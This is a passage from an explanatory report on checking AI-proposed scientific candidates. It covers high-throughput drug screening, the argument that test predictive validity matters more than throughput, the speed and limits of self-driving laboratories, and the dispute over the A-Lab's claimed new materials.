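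The best split also depends on what will happen to the untested candidates. A chemist who plans to use an AI's reaction conditions without checking each one needs a large random sample. A drug company that will test every drug before giving it to patients has less use for a random sample, especially if good candidates are rare. If 1% of candidates work, a random sample of 100 would contain no working drugs more than a third of the time.

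## Cheap tests for every candidate, as in high-throughput screening

Drug companies faced a similar problem in the 1990s, when new chemical methods produced very large numbers of candidate compounds. They made tests small and cheap enough to run on every compound.

### Making a million compounds from 300 parts

Chemists traditionally made new compounds one at a time. *Combinatorial chemistry* makes them in bulk by joining chemical building blocks in every possible combination. If a molecule has three positions and a chemist has 100 building blocks for each, the resulting collection, or *library*, contains 100 × 100 × 100 = 1 million compounds.

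A chemist can make a million compounds with 300 reactions using split-and-pool synthesis. She attaches a different building block to tiny plastic beads in each of 100 vessels. She then mixes the beads, divides them among 100 vessels again and adds a different second building block to each. After a third round, she has made all million compounds, provided there are enough beads. Adding one more building block at one position requires one more reaction and produces 10,000 more compounds.

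*When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) cites an estimate that by the end of the 1990s, combinatorial chemistry let each chemist make perhaps 800 times as many drug-like molecules a year. Companies put growing numbers of these compounds through automated tests, according to *Fighting Antimicrobial Resistance*.

A combinatorial library is less varied than its size suggests, because its compounds usually share a common core. If that core doesn't fit the target protein, every compound may fail, even in a library of a million. Very few approved drugs began in a purely combinatorial library. The usual example is sorafenib, a cancer drug that US regulators approved in 2005. Combinatorial chemistry has been more useful for making variants of molecules that already show promise.

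### The steps of a screening campaign

*High-throughput screening* means using machines to run the same small, cheap test on very many compounds. Robots put the compounds into plastic plates with hundreds of tiny wells, and a detector reads each well.

Scientists first design the test, or *assay*, around something a machine can measure in a well, such as the activity of an enzyme or the growth of bacteria. They then check that it separates a substance known to work from one known not to. A common measure of assay quality is

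Z′ = 1 − 3(*σ*₊ + *σ*₋) / |*μ*₊ − *μ*₋|

where *μ*₊ and *σ*₊ are the average and standard deviation of readings for the working substance, and *μ*₋ and *σ*₋ are those for the inactive one. If the averages are 100 and 10 and the standard deviations are 5 and 4, Z′ is 1 − 27/90 = 0.7. Laboratories usually want at least 0.5. But an assay can have an excellent Z′ and poor predictive validity, because the formula contains nothing about patients.

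In the primary screen, the laboratory usually tests each compound once, at a single concentration. Suppose 500 of a million compounds are active, and the laboratory counts a compound as a hit if its reading is more than three standard deviations above the average for inactive compounds. Random noise will give about 1,350 inactive compounds readings above that threshold. If 80% of the active compounds also exceed it, the laboratory has about 1,750 hits, of which only 400 are active.

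Repeating the test on those hits removes nearly all those that passed by chance. About two of those 1,350 would pass again, along with about 320 of the active compounds. A repeat doesn't catch compounds that interfere with the assay the same way every time. Some glow at the wavelength the detector reads, some clump into particles that bind the enzyme, and some react with almost any protein.

The laboratory next tests each surviving compound at a range of concentrations. A real effect should usually grow with the dose, and the results show how much of the compound is needed for half the maximum effect. A second assay then measures the same effect in a different way. For example, a compound that glows can create a false signal in a light detector, but its glow doesn't affect an instrument that weighs the reaction's products. Chemists can also run the first assay without its target to find compounds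 that interfere with the assay itself, and check that each sample is pure and correctly labelled.

*The repurposing of Tebipenem pivoxil as alternative therapy for severe gastrointestinal infections* describes a screen by the drug company GSK for compounds that act against *Shigella*, a gut bacterium. Researchers tested about 1.7 million compounds on a laboratory strain and repeated the test on the hits. They kept those that worked at concentrations below 1 micromolar and tried them on two strains isolated in Vietnam. After these four stages, 2,269 compounds remained, or about one in 750. Some of these may already have been known to act against bacteria, because the researchers had included 4,000 such compounds. Tebipenem pivoxil is itself an existing antibiotic.

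At a workshop summarized in the National Research Council's *Challenges in Screening* (2014), Karen Shaw, a biologist at Cubist Pharmaceuticals, reported the percentage lost at each stage of another screening campaign. Her team at Trius Therapeutics, which Cubist later bought, had screened 22,000 samples from marine sources. The number left at each stage can be calculated from her percentages.

| Stage | Share removed | Samples left |
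|---|---|---|
| Starting collection | | 22,000 |
| Acts against bacteria | 93% | about 1,540 |
| Acts on one process in the cell, not several | 80% | about 310 |
| Passes tests for cross-resistance, DNA damage and similar problems | about half | about 150 |
| Worth developing by drug design | nearly all | "very few" |

In the second stage, the team tested whether a sample stopped bacteria from making DNA, RNA, protein or cell wall. It discarded samples that stopped several of these at once, since they were probably general poisons. For the last stage, it had to regrow the source organisms, separate the mixtures and work out the structure of each active compound. Shaw said these steps would always determine how fast this kind of screening could go.

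Synthetic compounds face a similar delay. *On drug discovery against infectious diseases and academic medicinal chemistry contributions* notes that a laboratory can screen millions of chemicals in a few months, but making even a handful of variants of one hit can take just as long. A project may need up to thousands of variants. Faster screening has therefore lengthened the queue of compounds waiting to be made.

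### GSK's search for new antibiotics

After scientists published the first complete genome of a bacterium in 1995, companies could search for genes that bacteria need and people lack. A drug that blocked the product of such a gene might kill the bacteria without harming the patient. GSK evaluated more than 300 genes and ran 70 high-throughput screening campaigns over seven years (Payne, Gwynn and colleagues, 2007, *Drugs for bad bugs*).

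According to Shaw, the campaigns produced 16 hits and five *leads*, meaning compounds worth improving. GSK's chemists optimized two of the leads, and neither reached human trials. Vallance (2014), then GSK's head of research, reports that Pfizer's 62 campaigns produced four leads. Both companies got leads from about 7% of their campaigns, while Vallance puts the industry average across all diseases at 80%. Antibiotics are therefore an unusually bad case, and GSK's results don't show that screening generally fails to find leads.

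GSK had mainly tested compounds on isolated enzymes. To kill a bacterium, a compound also has to get inside it and stay there, which is difficult with many of the most troublesome bacteria because they have two membranes and pumps that expel foreign chemicals. *Integrating bacterial molecular genetics with chemical biology for renewed antibacterial drug discovery* reports that enzyme screens favoured compounds that bound tightly but dissolved better in fat than in water, and that chemists then struggled to make these compounds work on whole cells.

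The choice of assay was not the whole problem, since testing on live bacteria did not solve it. Pfizer used a mix of enzyme and whole-cell tests and had almost the same success rate as GSK. *48,015 → 0* (Rex and Bradford, 2024) reports a later attempt by GARDP, a non-profit antibiotic developer, which tested 48,015 compounds on live, drug-resistant strains of two bacteria. GARDP had chosen 38,415 of them using rules about which molecules get into such bacteria and stay there. The campaign produced two confirmed hits and no leads.

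These results suggest that the libraries contained very few potential antibiotics. Shaw blames their design, because companies had built them around rules for drugs against other diseases, and most antibiotics don't follow those rules. By the rule of three, finding no leads in 48,015 tests is compatible with a true rate of up to about one in 16,000, so a library of a million similar compounds could contain anywhere from none to about 60 leads.

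### Fewer drugs for each dollar

Screening is one of several technologies that became much more productive while drug development as a whole became less so. Scannell and Bosley cite a tenfold fall since the mid-1990s in the cost of testing a compound library against a protein. But the number of new drugs that US regulators approved per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, fell roughly a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010. This decline is called Eroom's Law, which reverses the spelling of "Moore" in Moore's Law, the name for the steady improvement of computer chips.

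*Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D* notes that the number of drug approvals did not fall. It stayed at about 20 to 30 a year until around 2010 and has since roughly doubled, while spending per drug rose enormously. Approvals are also a crude measure of benefit, since a vaccine used by billions of people counts the same as a drug that adds little to existing treatments.

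High-throughput screening can't have caused most of the decline in drugs per dollar. At a steady rate of one halving every nine years, the figure would have fallen more than twentyfold by 1990, before companies screened on this scale. But it kept falling for about 20 years afterwards, which is more awkward for supporters of screening.

One explanation for the decline is that scientists found the easiest drugs first. Scannell and Bosley object that this argument is often circular, because people judge how easy a drug was to find by how much the research cost. Another explanation is competition from old drugs. When a patent expires, the drug becomes much cheaper but works as well as before, so a new drug for the same disease has to be considerably better to earn money. Generic drugs now make up more than 90% of US prescriptions, which pushes companies towards diseases that have resisted treatment.

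Other explanations include more cautious regulators and companies that add staff and money without getting better results. Scannell also points to the loss of methods that were productive but are now considered unacceptable. In the 1950s and 1960s, doctors tried new compounds on patients with far fewer safeguards, which gave quick and direct evidence of what worked in people. These explanations can all be partly right, and several would apply even if every screening assay were excellent.

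### Why a better test can beat more tests

Scannell and Bosley argue that the tests got worse at predicting what happens in patients. They measure this predictive validity by the correlation between a test's results and the real outcomes. In their model, the results and outcomes both follow bell curves, and a company continues with only the compounds that score above a threshold. Screening more compounds lets it set a higher threshold.

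The effect is easiest to see when a company picks the single best-scoring compound. On average, that compound's true quality equals its score multiplied by the correlation between score and quality, with both measured in standard deviations above the average. The top score averages about 3.9 among 10,000 compounds, 4.4 among 100,000 and 4.9 among a million. The table shows the average true quality of the compound picked.

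| Correlation with the real outcome | 10,000 compounds | 100,000 compounds | 1,000,000 compounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| 0.6 | 2.3 | 2.6 | 2.9 |

Raising the correlation between test scores and real quality from 0.4 to 0.5 helps about as much as screening a hundred times as many compounds. Screening more compounds raises the top score slowly because extreme scores become rare very quickly, whereas a better correlation means that more of the top score reflects real quality. If a compound had to be three standard deviations above average in quality to become a drug, the top scorer among 10,000 would succeed about 6% of the time with a correlation of 0.4. Screening ten times as many compounds would raise this to about 9%, and a correlation of 0.5 with the original 10,000 would raise it to about 11%.

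Scannell and Bosley find the same pattern when they vary the threshold and the share of compounds that could succeed. Over much of the range they studied, raising the correlation by 0.1 helped more than screening ten times as many compounds. The exceptions were cases where the test was very good and successes were very rare, in which screening more compounds helped a lot. With a very poor test, even several orders of magnitude more screening made little difference.

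Adding tests in sequence doesn't necessarily make up for poor ones. In one of their examples, a tenth of all compounds could succeed, and each test passed the top tenth. A single test with a correlation of 0.9 needed 14 compounds for each success it found. Two tests with correlations of 0.7 needed 33, and three with correlations of 0.6 needed 70, because each test also rejected some good compounds. A second test can even make the results worse if it correlates strongly with the first but only weakly with the real outcome.

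They use the model to explain Eroom's Law. A disease with a good laboratory test gets good drugs, and companies then have little reason to use the test again. Researchers move on to diseases such as advanced Alzheimer's, where laboratory tests predict poorly, and keep using those tests because nothing better exists. The average quality of the tests in use therefore falls, which could cancel out large gains in speed.

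Management may make the problem worse. Scannell and Bosley note that a company can easily count the compounds it screens and report the total to senior managers, but the predictive validity of a new test is an educated guess at best. Scannell adds that companies can patent molecules but find it hard to profit from a better disease model, because competitors can use what it reveals without paying for it. About 1,500 cancer compounds were in human trials in 2018, and he says nearly everyone involved considered the laboratory models used to choose them inadequate.

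### Weaknesses in the argument

The comparison between a 0.1 gain in correlation and a tenfold gain in throughput leaves out the cost of each. A company can buy more robots, but it may not know how to raise a test's correlation with the outcome in patients. The throughput gain might be the better investment if it cost a thousandth as much.

Nobody can measure the correlation precisely either, because that would require giving patients many compounds, including ones that performed badly in the laboratory. Scannell and Bosley accept this and recommend comparing existing tests on diseases that already have some approved drugs. Until researchers do that widely, the claim that tests have become less predictive remains a hypothesis. Inferring that a test is poor because the drugs it selected failed also risks the circular reasoning that Scannell and Bosley criticize in the argument about easy drugs.

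Scannell and Bosley used bell curves, and they often, but not always, got similar results when they repeated the analysis with other distributions. More importantly, they set aside the question of which compounds to put in the library. GARDP's screen on live bacteria was probably more likely to predict a useful drug than a test on an isolated enzyme, but neither could find an antibiotic if the library didn't contain one.

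The rise in drug approvals after 2010 offers some support for their view. Scannell attributes it partly to genetic methods that match a disease mechanism to the patients who have it, which makes laboratory models of some rare diseases and cancers more predictive. But the resulting drugs have fewer eligible patients on average, so the number of approvals overstates the recovery.

### What screening has delivered

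According to a 2023 review cited by Rex and Bradford, the tuberculosis drug bedaquiline was then the only antibiotic approved since 2000 that had begun as a screening hit. GSK's gepotidacin has since become another. Drug Hunter's *molecules of the month* traces it to an "unbiased antibacterial screen" followed by chemical optimization. US regulators approved it for urinary tract infections in March 2025 and later for gonorrhoea, according to *Characterization of gepotidacin activity*.

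In 2010, GSK described how this class of compounds works, and the first drug in the class was approved 15 years later. Early counts of screening's successes therefore could not have included it. They may also leave out other drugs still in development, but one or two successes is still few for so many screening campaigns.

GARDP has continued screening too. By 2024 it had tested 192,000 compounds and nearly 4,000 natural extracts, and analysed the properties of 3.5 million compounds to help choose what to test. Of the 70 projects it had started, 22 were still active. Rex and Bradford also report an internal estimate from CARB-X, which funds antibiotic research, that the field needs about 6,000 basic research projects per decade to yield six important treatments. At one success per thousand projects, a long series of failures is weak evidence of whether the next campaign is worth running.

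*DNA-encoded libraries* make the first test even cheaper. Chemists attach each compound to a strand of DNA that records which building blocks it contains. They mix the whole library with a target protein in a single tube, wash away whatever doesn't stick and read the DNA on the compounds that remain. With 1,000 building blocks at each of three positions, the tube could hold a billion compounds, with no need for a separate well for each. Researchers have tested such libraries against 119 proteins from two species of bacteria.

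This method measures only binding to a protein, a weakness it shares with the enzyme screens for antibiotics. Chemists still have to remake each hit without its DNA tag and test it on cells, so the later stages take as long as before.

### AI candidates and compound libraries

A library compound is usually ready to test, because a company keeps it in stock or made it by a method designed for bulk production. An AI can propose a molecule that takes months to make, and a test costing a few cents is then a negligible part of the total cost. Testing every candidate cheaply works only if they are all cheap to make as well. An organization could restrict the AI to molecules it has in stock or can make by standard reactions, but it would then miss more unusual ones.

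Screening also requires one test that suits every candidate. A million molecules can go through the same enzyme assay, but testing the yeast hypotheses of Brunnsåker and colleagues required different combinations of nutrients and chemicals. Almost every entry in a list of proposed disease mechanisms might need a new experimental design.

The biggest difference is that a combinatorial library includes every combination of its parts, whereas an AI selects its candidates. The AI candidates that pass a cheap test could therefore be much more likely to be good. Suppose the test passes 80% of good candidates and 5% of bad ones. If one compound in 10,000 in a library is good, only about one in 600 of those that pass will be good. If one AI candidate in 20 is good, nearly half of those that pass will be good.

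That advantage shrinks if the AI and the test make the same mistakes. An AI trained on past results from an enzyme assay may learn to propose molecules that do well in that assay, including ones that interfere with it. Most of its candidates could then pass without being any more likely to help a patient. A library built without reference to the assay doesn't have this problem, although it contains far more useless compounds. The organization would learn more by testing the AI's candidates with a method unlike any in the training data, such as a test on live cells.

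Scannell expects AI to bring only modest gains in drug discovery in the near term, because the diseases that most need new drugs have poor laboratory models, and so poor data to train AI on. His essay predates the current AI systems, but a more capable AI would still need data that reflect what happens in patients. Choosing candidates carefully doesn't guarantee a high base rate either. GARDP's 48,015 compounds didn't have one, even though scientists had selected them using the best rules they had.

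## How self-driving laboratories work and how fast they are

High-throughput screening tests every compound in a collection, whereas a self-driving laboratory can use its early results to skip most of the possibilities.

*Toward self-driving laboratory 2.0 for chemistry and materials discovery* (Lee, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) divides a self-driving laboratory into automated instruments, AI that designs the experiments, and software that schedules the instruments and manages the data. Some laboratories fit all the instruments into one compact device, which is easy to control but usually suits a single application. Others have a separate station for each task and a robot that carries samples between them. These can do more kinds of work, but they cost more and need more complicated software.

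### One round of the loop

OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, which runs a robotic laboratory in Boston, tried to reduce the cost of cell-free protein synthesis. This technique makes proteins in a mixture of cell extract, DNA and chemicals rather than in living cells. Smith, Wong and colleagues describe in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* how OpenAI's language model GPT-5 searched for the recipe that would make a fluorescent protein at the lowest cost per gram.

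People set this goal and the *search space*, the range of recipes the AI could choose from. They fixed the reaction volume and drew up a list of reagents. When GPT-5 suggested other reagents, staff bought the ones that suppliers sold and added them to the list.

Most self-driving laboratories next use Bayesian optimization to choose experiments, but GPT-5 read the earlier results and proposed one plate of recipes at a time. Each plate held four copies of each of 78 recipes, plus controls.

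Software then has to turn the design into robot instructions. In Ginkgo's laboratory, a program checked that each plate had the right layout and used available reagents in allowed volumes. Some designs failed this check, so the team asked GPT-5 for twice as many as it needed. Other software converted those that passed into robot commands, using workflows that Ginkgo's staff had written. Two of the 480 plates in the main experiment still had serious errors. In one, a unit conversion mistake left only glucose and ribose in the wells.

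Robots dispensed the liquids, incubated the plates for about 20 hours and measured the fluorescence, which indicates how much protein each well contains. Staff prepared the reagents and loaded and unloaded the machines.

The results then went back to GPT-5, which wrote notes on the patterns it found and designed more recipes. Reshma Shetty of Ginkgo says in Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology* that the model could do this in the time it takes a person to get coffee and log in. In its early notes, GPT-5 pointed out that copies of the same recipe were giving very different results. In response, staff diluted some reagents and reformulated others so that the robots could dispense them accurately.

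### Measures of performance

*Throughput* is the number of experiments a laboratory completes in a given time, and *precision* is how closely repeats of the same experiment agree. On some of Ginkgo's early plates, results from copies of the same recipe had a standard deviation of more than 40% of their average. After the staff's changes, the typical figure was 17%. The error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of repeats, so at 40% the laboratory would have needed about 22 copies of each recipe to get the error as low as it was with four copies at 17%.

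*Unattended running time* is how long the laboratory can work before someone has to step in. *AgentChemist* (2026) reports up to eight hours for a robotic system that its developers tested on titration and weighing solids. *Degree of autonomy* is how much of the loop runs without people. It is hard to reduce to one number, because one system might choose its own experiments but need a person to load every sample, while another might load samples itself but need a person to choose the experiments.

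Two other measures compare a self-driving laboratory with a *reference strategy*, such as choosing recipes at random. Adesiji, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs*, define them as

acceleration factor = *n*(reference) / *n*(self-driving)

enhancement factor = *y*(self-driving) / *y*(reference)

where *n* is the number of experiments each strategy needs to reach a target, and *y* is the best result each has found after the same number of experiments.

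Suppose a chemist wants a yield of 80%. If choosing recipes at random takes 120 experiments to reach it and the self-driving laboratory takes 20, the acceleration factor is 6. If the best random recipe after 20 experiments yields 60%, the enhancement factor is 80/60, or about 1.3.

The enhancement factor can't exceed the best possible result divided by the median result, which is what a single random experiment typically gives. Adesiji and colleagues call this limit the *contrast*. If the best recipe yields 90% and the median recipe yields 60%, even a perfect AI can't exceed an enhancement factor of 1.5. In one search for tougher mechanical structures, the acceleration factor was 18 but the enhancement factor was only 1.2.

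### A median acceleration of six

Adesiji and colleagues collected 33 published acceleration factors for materials and chemistry. They ranged from 1.3 to 100, with a median of 6. To see what that means in practice, suppose a laboratory wants a recipe in the top 1%. The number of random experiments that gives it an even chance is the *n* for which

0.99ⁿ = 1/2

which is about 69. With an acceleration factor of 6, it would need about 12.

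The factor tended to be higher in searches with more variables. The enhancement factor usually peaked after 10 to 20 experiments per variable and then declined, because random choice also finds good recipes eventually.

Only seven of the 33 factors come from studies in which a laboratory physically ran both strategies. Nineteen come from replaying the search on data from earlier experiments, and the other seven come from computer models. The factor of 100 comes from a simulated search that used a model built from experimental data.

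The acceleration factor also depends on the target. For the mechanical structures, it was 18 when the target was the reference strategy's best result and 56 when it was the self-driving laboratory's best result. Another laboratory, Smart Dope, ran 150 experiments spread across its search space and then beat the best of them within four more. Adesiji and colleagues list its acceleration factor as 37.5 (150 divided by 4). But the four experiments relied on data from the first 150, so a laboratory starting from nothing would have needed 154.

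Random choice is also a weak baseline. Nineteen of the comparisons use it, and only one compares an optimizer with people. In that single-variable study, the experts needed 13 or 14 trials and the optimizer needed 10.

A harder test, which is not among the 33, compared Bayesian optimization with 50 expert chemists on existing data about one reaction. The chemists' yields were 15% higher over the first five experiments, when the optimizer had little data, but the optimizer had overtaken them on average by the fifteenth. It found the best conditions within 50 experiments, which none of the chemists did.

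The typical benefit may be smaller than the published median because researchers may be less likely to publish disappointing benchmarks. Adesiji and colleagues found 111 studies of self-driving laboratories, and only 40% of them reported a benchmark.

### Fewer experiments and more experiments per day

If a search would take 600 randomly chosen experiments, a laboratory that runs five a day would need 120 days. An acceleration factor of 6 would cut the number of experiments to 100, which would take 20 days. Robots that run 30 experiments a day would also finish in 20 days, but they would use materials for all 600. With both improvements, the search would take just over three days.

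The two gains can conflict. If the robots run 30 experiments at once, the model has to choose all 30 before it has any of their results. The search will probably take more experiments in total than if the model could learn from each one before choosing the next, although it may still finish sooner.

**An acceleration factor applies only when one result provides information about the others.** A laboratory searching 600 similar recipes can stop once it finds one that is good enough. If it has 600 unrelated claims to check, it has to test them all, and only higher throughput will make that faster. The median acceleration of six therefore doesn't mean that a self-driving laboratory can check six times as many AI answers.

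### Four systems compared

Published systems do such different jobs that their speeds are hard to compare. A group at North Carolina State University (NC State) built PoLARIS, which makes light-emitting nanocrystals. *An AI-native experimental laboratory for autonomous biomolecular engineering* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes AutoDNA, a system at Shanghai Jiao Tong University that runs a range of experiments on DNA and RNA. R&D World reports that AutoLabs, from the US Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), turns a scientist's request into instructions for a laboratory robot.

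| System | Task | Experiments and time | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoLARIS | Find the brightest lead-free nanocrystals of one type | 120 experiments in 12 hours | Chose the ingredients and the goal |
| AutoDNA | Write a sentence into DNA and read it back | One cycle of 9,365 instrument steps in 163 hours | Made the request and refilled reagents |
| GPT-5 and Ginkgo | Make a protein more cheaply | More than 36,000 recipes in six months | Wrote the robot workflows, prepared materials, improved the DNA and cell extract |
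| AutoLabs | Turn requests into robot instructions | Robot fully executed two of five test protocols | Set the task and reviewed the instructions |

The self-driving laboratory PoLARIS averaged one experiment every six minutes. According to NC State's *AI-Powered Lab Discovers Brighter Lead-Free Nanomaterials in 12 Hours*, each recipe produces a droplet that serves as a tiny reaction vessel, and instruments analyse it automatically. The AI then adjusts the ingredients, temperature and reaction time for the next round. This speed depends on a reaction that works in a droplet and a property that instruments can measure with light.

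AutoDNA carried out nearly one instrument step a minute but produced only one final result, a 46-byte sentence that it stored in 78 short DNA strands and recovered correctly. Its AI agents did more of the planning than AI does in most self-driving laboratories. In a separate experiment on making DNA, they searched the literature, wrote code for the instruments and decided which conditions to vary. Over a few rounds, the average yield for adding each DNA letter rose from 93% to 98%, comparable to what human experts had achieved.

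GPT-5's best recipe made protein for $422 a gram, about 40% less than the $698 reported by Michael Jewett's laboratory at Stanford. Jewett told Scientific American that this was "a pretty big deal". According to the magazine, the project took two months, but Smith and colleagues report that it took six months and that the last three of its six rounds took two months.

The AI's contribution to the improvement is hard to determine. Performance jumped in the fourth round, when the team gave GPT-5 internet access, data-analysis tools and a preprint of the Stanford paper, but the team had also just improved the DNA and cell extract. The team didn't run a parallel search with a different strategy, so the project has no acceleration factor.

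The $422 figure also comes from tests that people ran by hand in small tubes, where reactions get more oxygen than in the robots' plates. The winning recipe produced 3.04 grams of protein per litre in the tubes but only 0.29 in the plates. Another recipe did better in the plates, at 0.78, but worse in the tubes, at 2.77, so the automated test was an imperfect guide to how recipes would perform in the tubes. When the team tried one of the leading recipes on 12 other proteins, only six appeared clearly on a standard gel.

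For four of the five test experiments, the final version of AutoLabs always produced instructions that loaded into the robot, but the robot fully executed only two. All the tests used one instrument in one laboratory. An expert working with AutoLabs improved the results but still missed errors, including an unintended delay that disabled a timed experiment. When non-experts answered the system's questions, the results were less accurate than when it worked alone. PNNL (2026) envisions experts guiding the overall strategy while the AI handles the details.

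### Optimizing a recipe and checking unrelated claims

Ginkgo's robots tested more than 36,000 recipes, but all were attempts to make one protein more cheaply. Only the amounts of the ingredients changed, while the robot workflow and measurement stayed much the same. *Large Language Models Transform Organic Synthesis From Reaction Prediction to Automation* (2025) describes a similar case, a catalysis system called Flex-Cat that ran 680 experiments in three campaigns.

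Like high-throughput screening, this doesn't work for unrelated claims, because each may need a new test. *AgentChemist* calls the difficulty of automating such varied work the "long-tail challenge".

Some systems are more flexible. In *A Self-Driving Lab for Nano- and Advanced Materials Synthesis*, Zaki, Prinz and Ruehle (2025) used their MINERVA system to make, purify and measure seven materials from five very different classes. AutoDNA can also switch between several kinds of experiment and rewrite its code when an instrument is busy. But MINERVA is designed for materials and AutoDNA works with DNA and RNA, so neither could run Peltz's liver test without new equipment and procedures.

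The A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory comes closer to checking a list of separate candidates. *Sustainable Materials Design With Multi‐Modal Artificial Intelligence* reports that the lab made 36 of 57 target materials in 17 days, although outside researchers later questioned whether the materials were new. Its robots could attempt all 57 because each was an inorganic solid that might be made by heating powders.

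An AI that writes reliable protocols would remove some of the work of switching between tests, but the laboratory would still have to show that each new test can detect a real effect. For a one-off claim, this may take longer than running the test.

### Waiting, cost and upkeep

OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers protein synthesis cost* describes iteration as the bottleneck in much of life science and says autonomous laboratories remove it. These laboratories can remove the delay while people analyse data and plan the next experiment, but not the time the experiment itself takes. At PoLARIS's pace, 120 experiments run one after another take 12 hours. They would take 100 days if each needed a 20-hour incubation, and nearly seven years if each needed three weeks, as Peltz's organoids do.

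Ginkgo avoided most of that wait by testing thousands of recipes in each round, but this gave GPT-5 only six rounds to learn from the results. Each round took a month on average, so the 20-hour incubation was not the main limit on the project. Most of the time presumably went to running dozens of plates, preparing materials and improving the process.

Automation saves labour, but every test still uses materials. Smith and colleagues say that reagents and consumables, rather than staff, account for most of the cost of experiments in autonomous laboratories. If each test used $5 of materials, 1,000 tests a week would cost $260,000 a year, excluding the robots. Lee and colleagues say that laboratories with separate stations can be too expensive and complex for some researchers.

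Long procedures also require very reliable equipment. If each of AutoDNA's 9,365 steps had a one in 10,000 chance of ruining the run, only about 39% of runs would succeed. Real systems can recover from some errors, but they need people to replace worn parts, refill reagents and investigate unexpected results. A heavy workload can also change the experiment. When Ginkgo's laboratory was busy, some reactions incubated for longer or shorter than the intended 20 hours.

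These limits make experiments hard to repeat at scale, even when robots do the work. *ChemWorld* (2026) attributes the problem to limited samples, limited access to instruments and the time each experiment takes. Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* points out that people still have to verify and interpret the results.

### How much of the backlog robots could absorb

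In the earlier example, an AI proposes 1,000 candidates a week and a laboratory can test 40. If all the candidates were recipes for cell-free protein synthesis, Ginkgo's system could keep up, since it averaged about 1,400 recipes a week over six months. A good optimizer might not need to test them all.

A mixed list would be much harder. If 30% of the candidates suited tests the robots can already run, the robots could check those 300 and people could check 40 of the other 700. The backlog would then grow by 660 a week instead of 960, and faster robots wouldn't slow that growth any further.

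Automating more kinds of test would slow the growth of the backlog. If each new protocol suited 20 of the waiting candidates every week, and the robots had time to run the extra tests, 33 new protocols would stop the backlog from growing. But engineers would probably automate the most common tests first, so later protocols would suit fewer candidates. If every remaining candidate needed its own protocol, the laboratory would need 660 new ones a week.

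## When an automated laboratory reports a wrong result

Robots shorten the queue of untested candidates only if their results are right. In November 2023, researchers at Berkeley reported that their automated laboratory, the A-Lab, had made 41 new materials. Just over three months later, a group of chemists concluded that the lab had made no new materials.

### What the A-Lab was asked to make

The A-Lab makes inorganic solids by mixing powders and heating them. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes how the team chose the lab's targets. From the Materials Project, a database of crystal structures, they picked compounds that calculations predicted would be stable but that were missing from a database of known crystals. They removed compositions that appeared in a handbook or in a collection of recipes from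 more than 24,000 papers, along with compounds likely to react with air. Of the remaining 146, they chose 58 with readily available ingredients.

Software trained on published recipes proposed up to five for each target. Robots weighed out the powders, mixed them with ethanol and ceramic balls, and dried the mixture in a crucible. A robot arm put up to eight crucibles into a furnace, which held them at the chosen temperature for four hours. Another arm ground the cooled product and moved it to an X-ray instrument for an eight-minute scan. If less than half of the product was the target, the software could plan another recipe. People refilled the powders and cleaned the sample holders.

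The A-Lab tried 355 recipes in 17 days. Szymanski and colleagues reported that it had made 41 of the 58 targets, or 71%. As far as they knew, 52 of the 58 had never been made before. They made two more targets by hand, regrinding one product and heating the other to a higher temperature, which brought the total to 43.

### How software read the X-ray patterns

A crystal repeats the same arrangement of atoms many times. When X-rays hit a powdered crystal, they scatter strongly at certain angles, which a detector records as peaks. The positions of the peaks depend on the distances between layers of atoms, and their heights depend on which atoms sit where. A mixture of materials produces overlapping sets of peaks.

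For each target, the researchers trained a neural network to recognize the target and known compounds containing the same elements. They had no measured pattern for the target, so they calculated one from its structure in the Materials Project. The network predicted which compounds were most likely to be in the powder. A second AI program then performed *Rietveld refinement*, which adjusts a model of the sample until the pattern calculated from it matches the measured one as closely as possible. If the match was poor, a person took over.

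The second program had little training for such a varied set of materials. According to the paper's supplementary information, the researchers trained it on eight patterns, all from samples of one compound, and tested it on three mixtures of two other compounds.

### Poor fits and missing order

In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) examined all 43 claimed materials. The A-Lab's developers had counted seven as only partial successes, because the target made up less than half of the product. Leeman and colleagues found at least one problem with 35 of the other 36, and many had more than one.

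| Problem | Compounds affected, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| The model fits the measured pattern very poorly | 18 |
| The researchers fitted a different structure from the one predicted | 8 |
| Nothing shows that the atoms are ordered as predicted | 24 |
| The compound was already in the database of known crystals | 3 |

In one case, the A-Lab reported an oxide of barium, zirconium and tin, but its model left several strong peaks unexplained. Leeman and colleagues could account for all the obvious peaks with two of the starting materials and two known compounds, so the reaction had probably not finished.

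The most common problem, missing evidence of order, is harder to see in the data. Many crystals can exist in an ordered form, where two kinds of atom occupy separate sites, or a disordered form, where they share the same sites at random. The two forms are like two brick walls laid out the same way, with the same number of red and white bricks in each, where the colours alternate in one wall and are placed at random in the other.

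X-ray diffraction averages over an enormous number of repeating units, so a disordered crystal looks as if every shared site held the same average atom. Ordering can make the repeating unit larger or less symmetrical, which adds peaks or changes their heights. But X-rays scatter off electrons, so these changes may be too faint to detect if the two kinds of atom have nearly the same number of electrons, as tin (50) and antimony (51) do.

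One of the A-Lab's targets was an ordered oxide of lead, tin and antimony. Its calculated X-ray diffraction pattern is almost identical to that of a disordered compound that chemists described in the 1980s. Leeman and colleagues fitted the A-Lab's data well with that disordered compound and some tin oxide.

In other cases, X-rays could distinguish the ordered form from the disordered one. Magnesium has 12 electrons and nickel has 28, so the ordered form of Mg₃NiO₄ should produce a peak at about 21 degrees. The measured pattern has no such peak. Szymanski and colleagues fitted a disordered structure to it, and disordered mixtures of magnesium and nickel oxides were already well known.

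Leeman and colleagues argue that if known compounds explain a pattern, there is no reason to claim a new compound. Such an explanation doesn't prove that the ordered compound was absent, especially where its pattern is nearly identical to that of a known compound. Their fits relied on data they traced from published plots, and they don't present those fits as definitive. But a laboratory that claims a new compound has to support the claim with more than an ambiguous pattern.

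### What the correction changed

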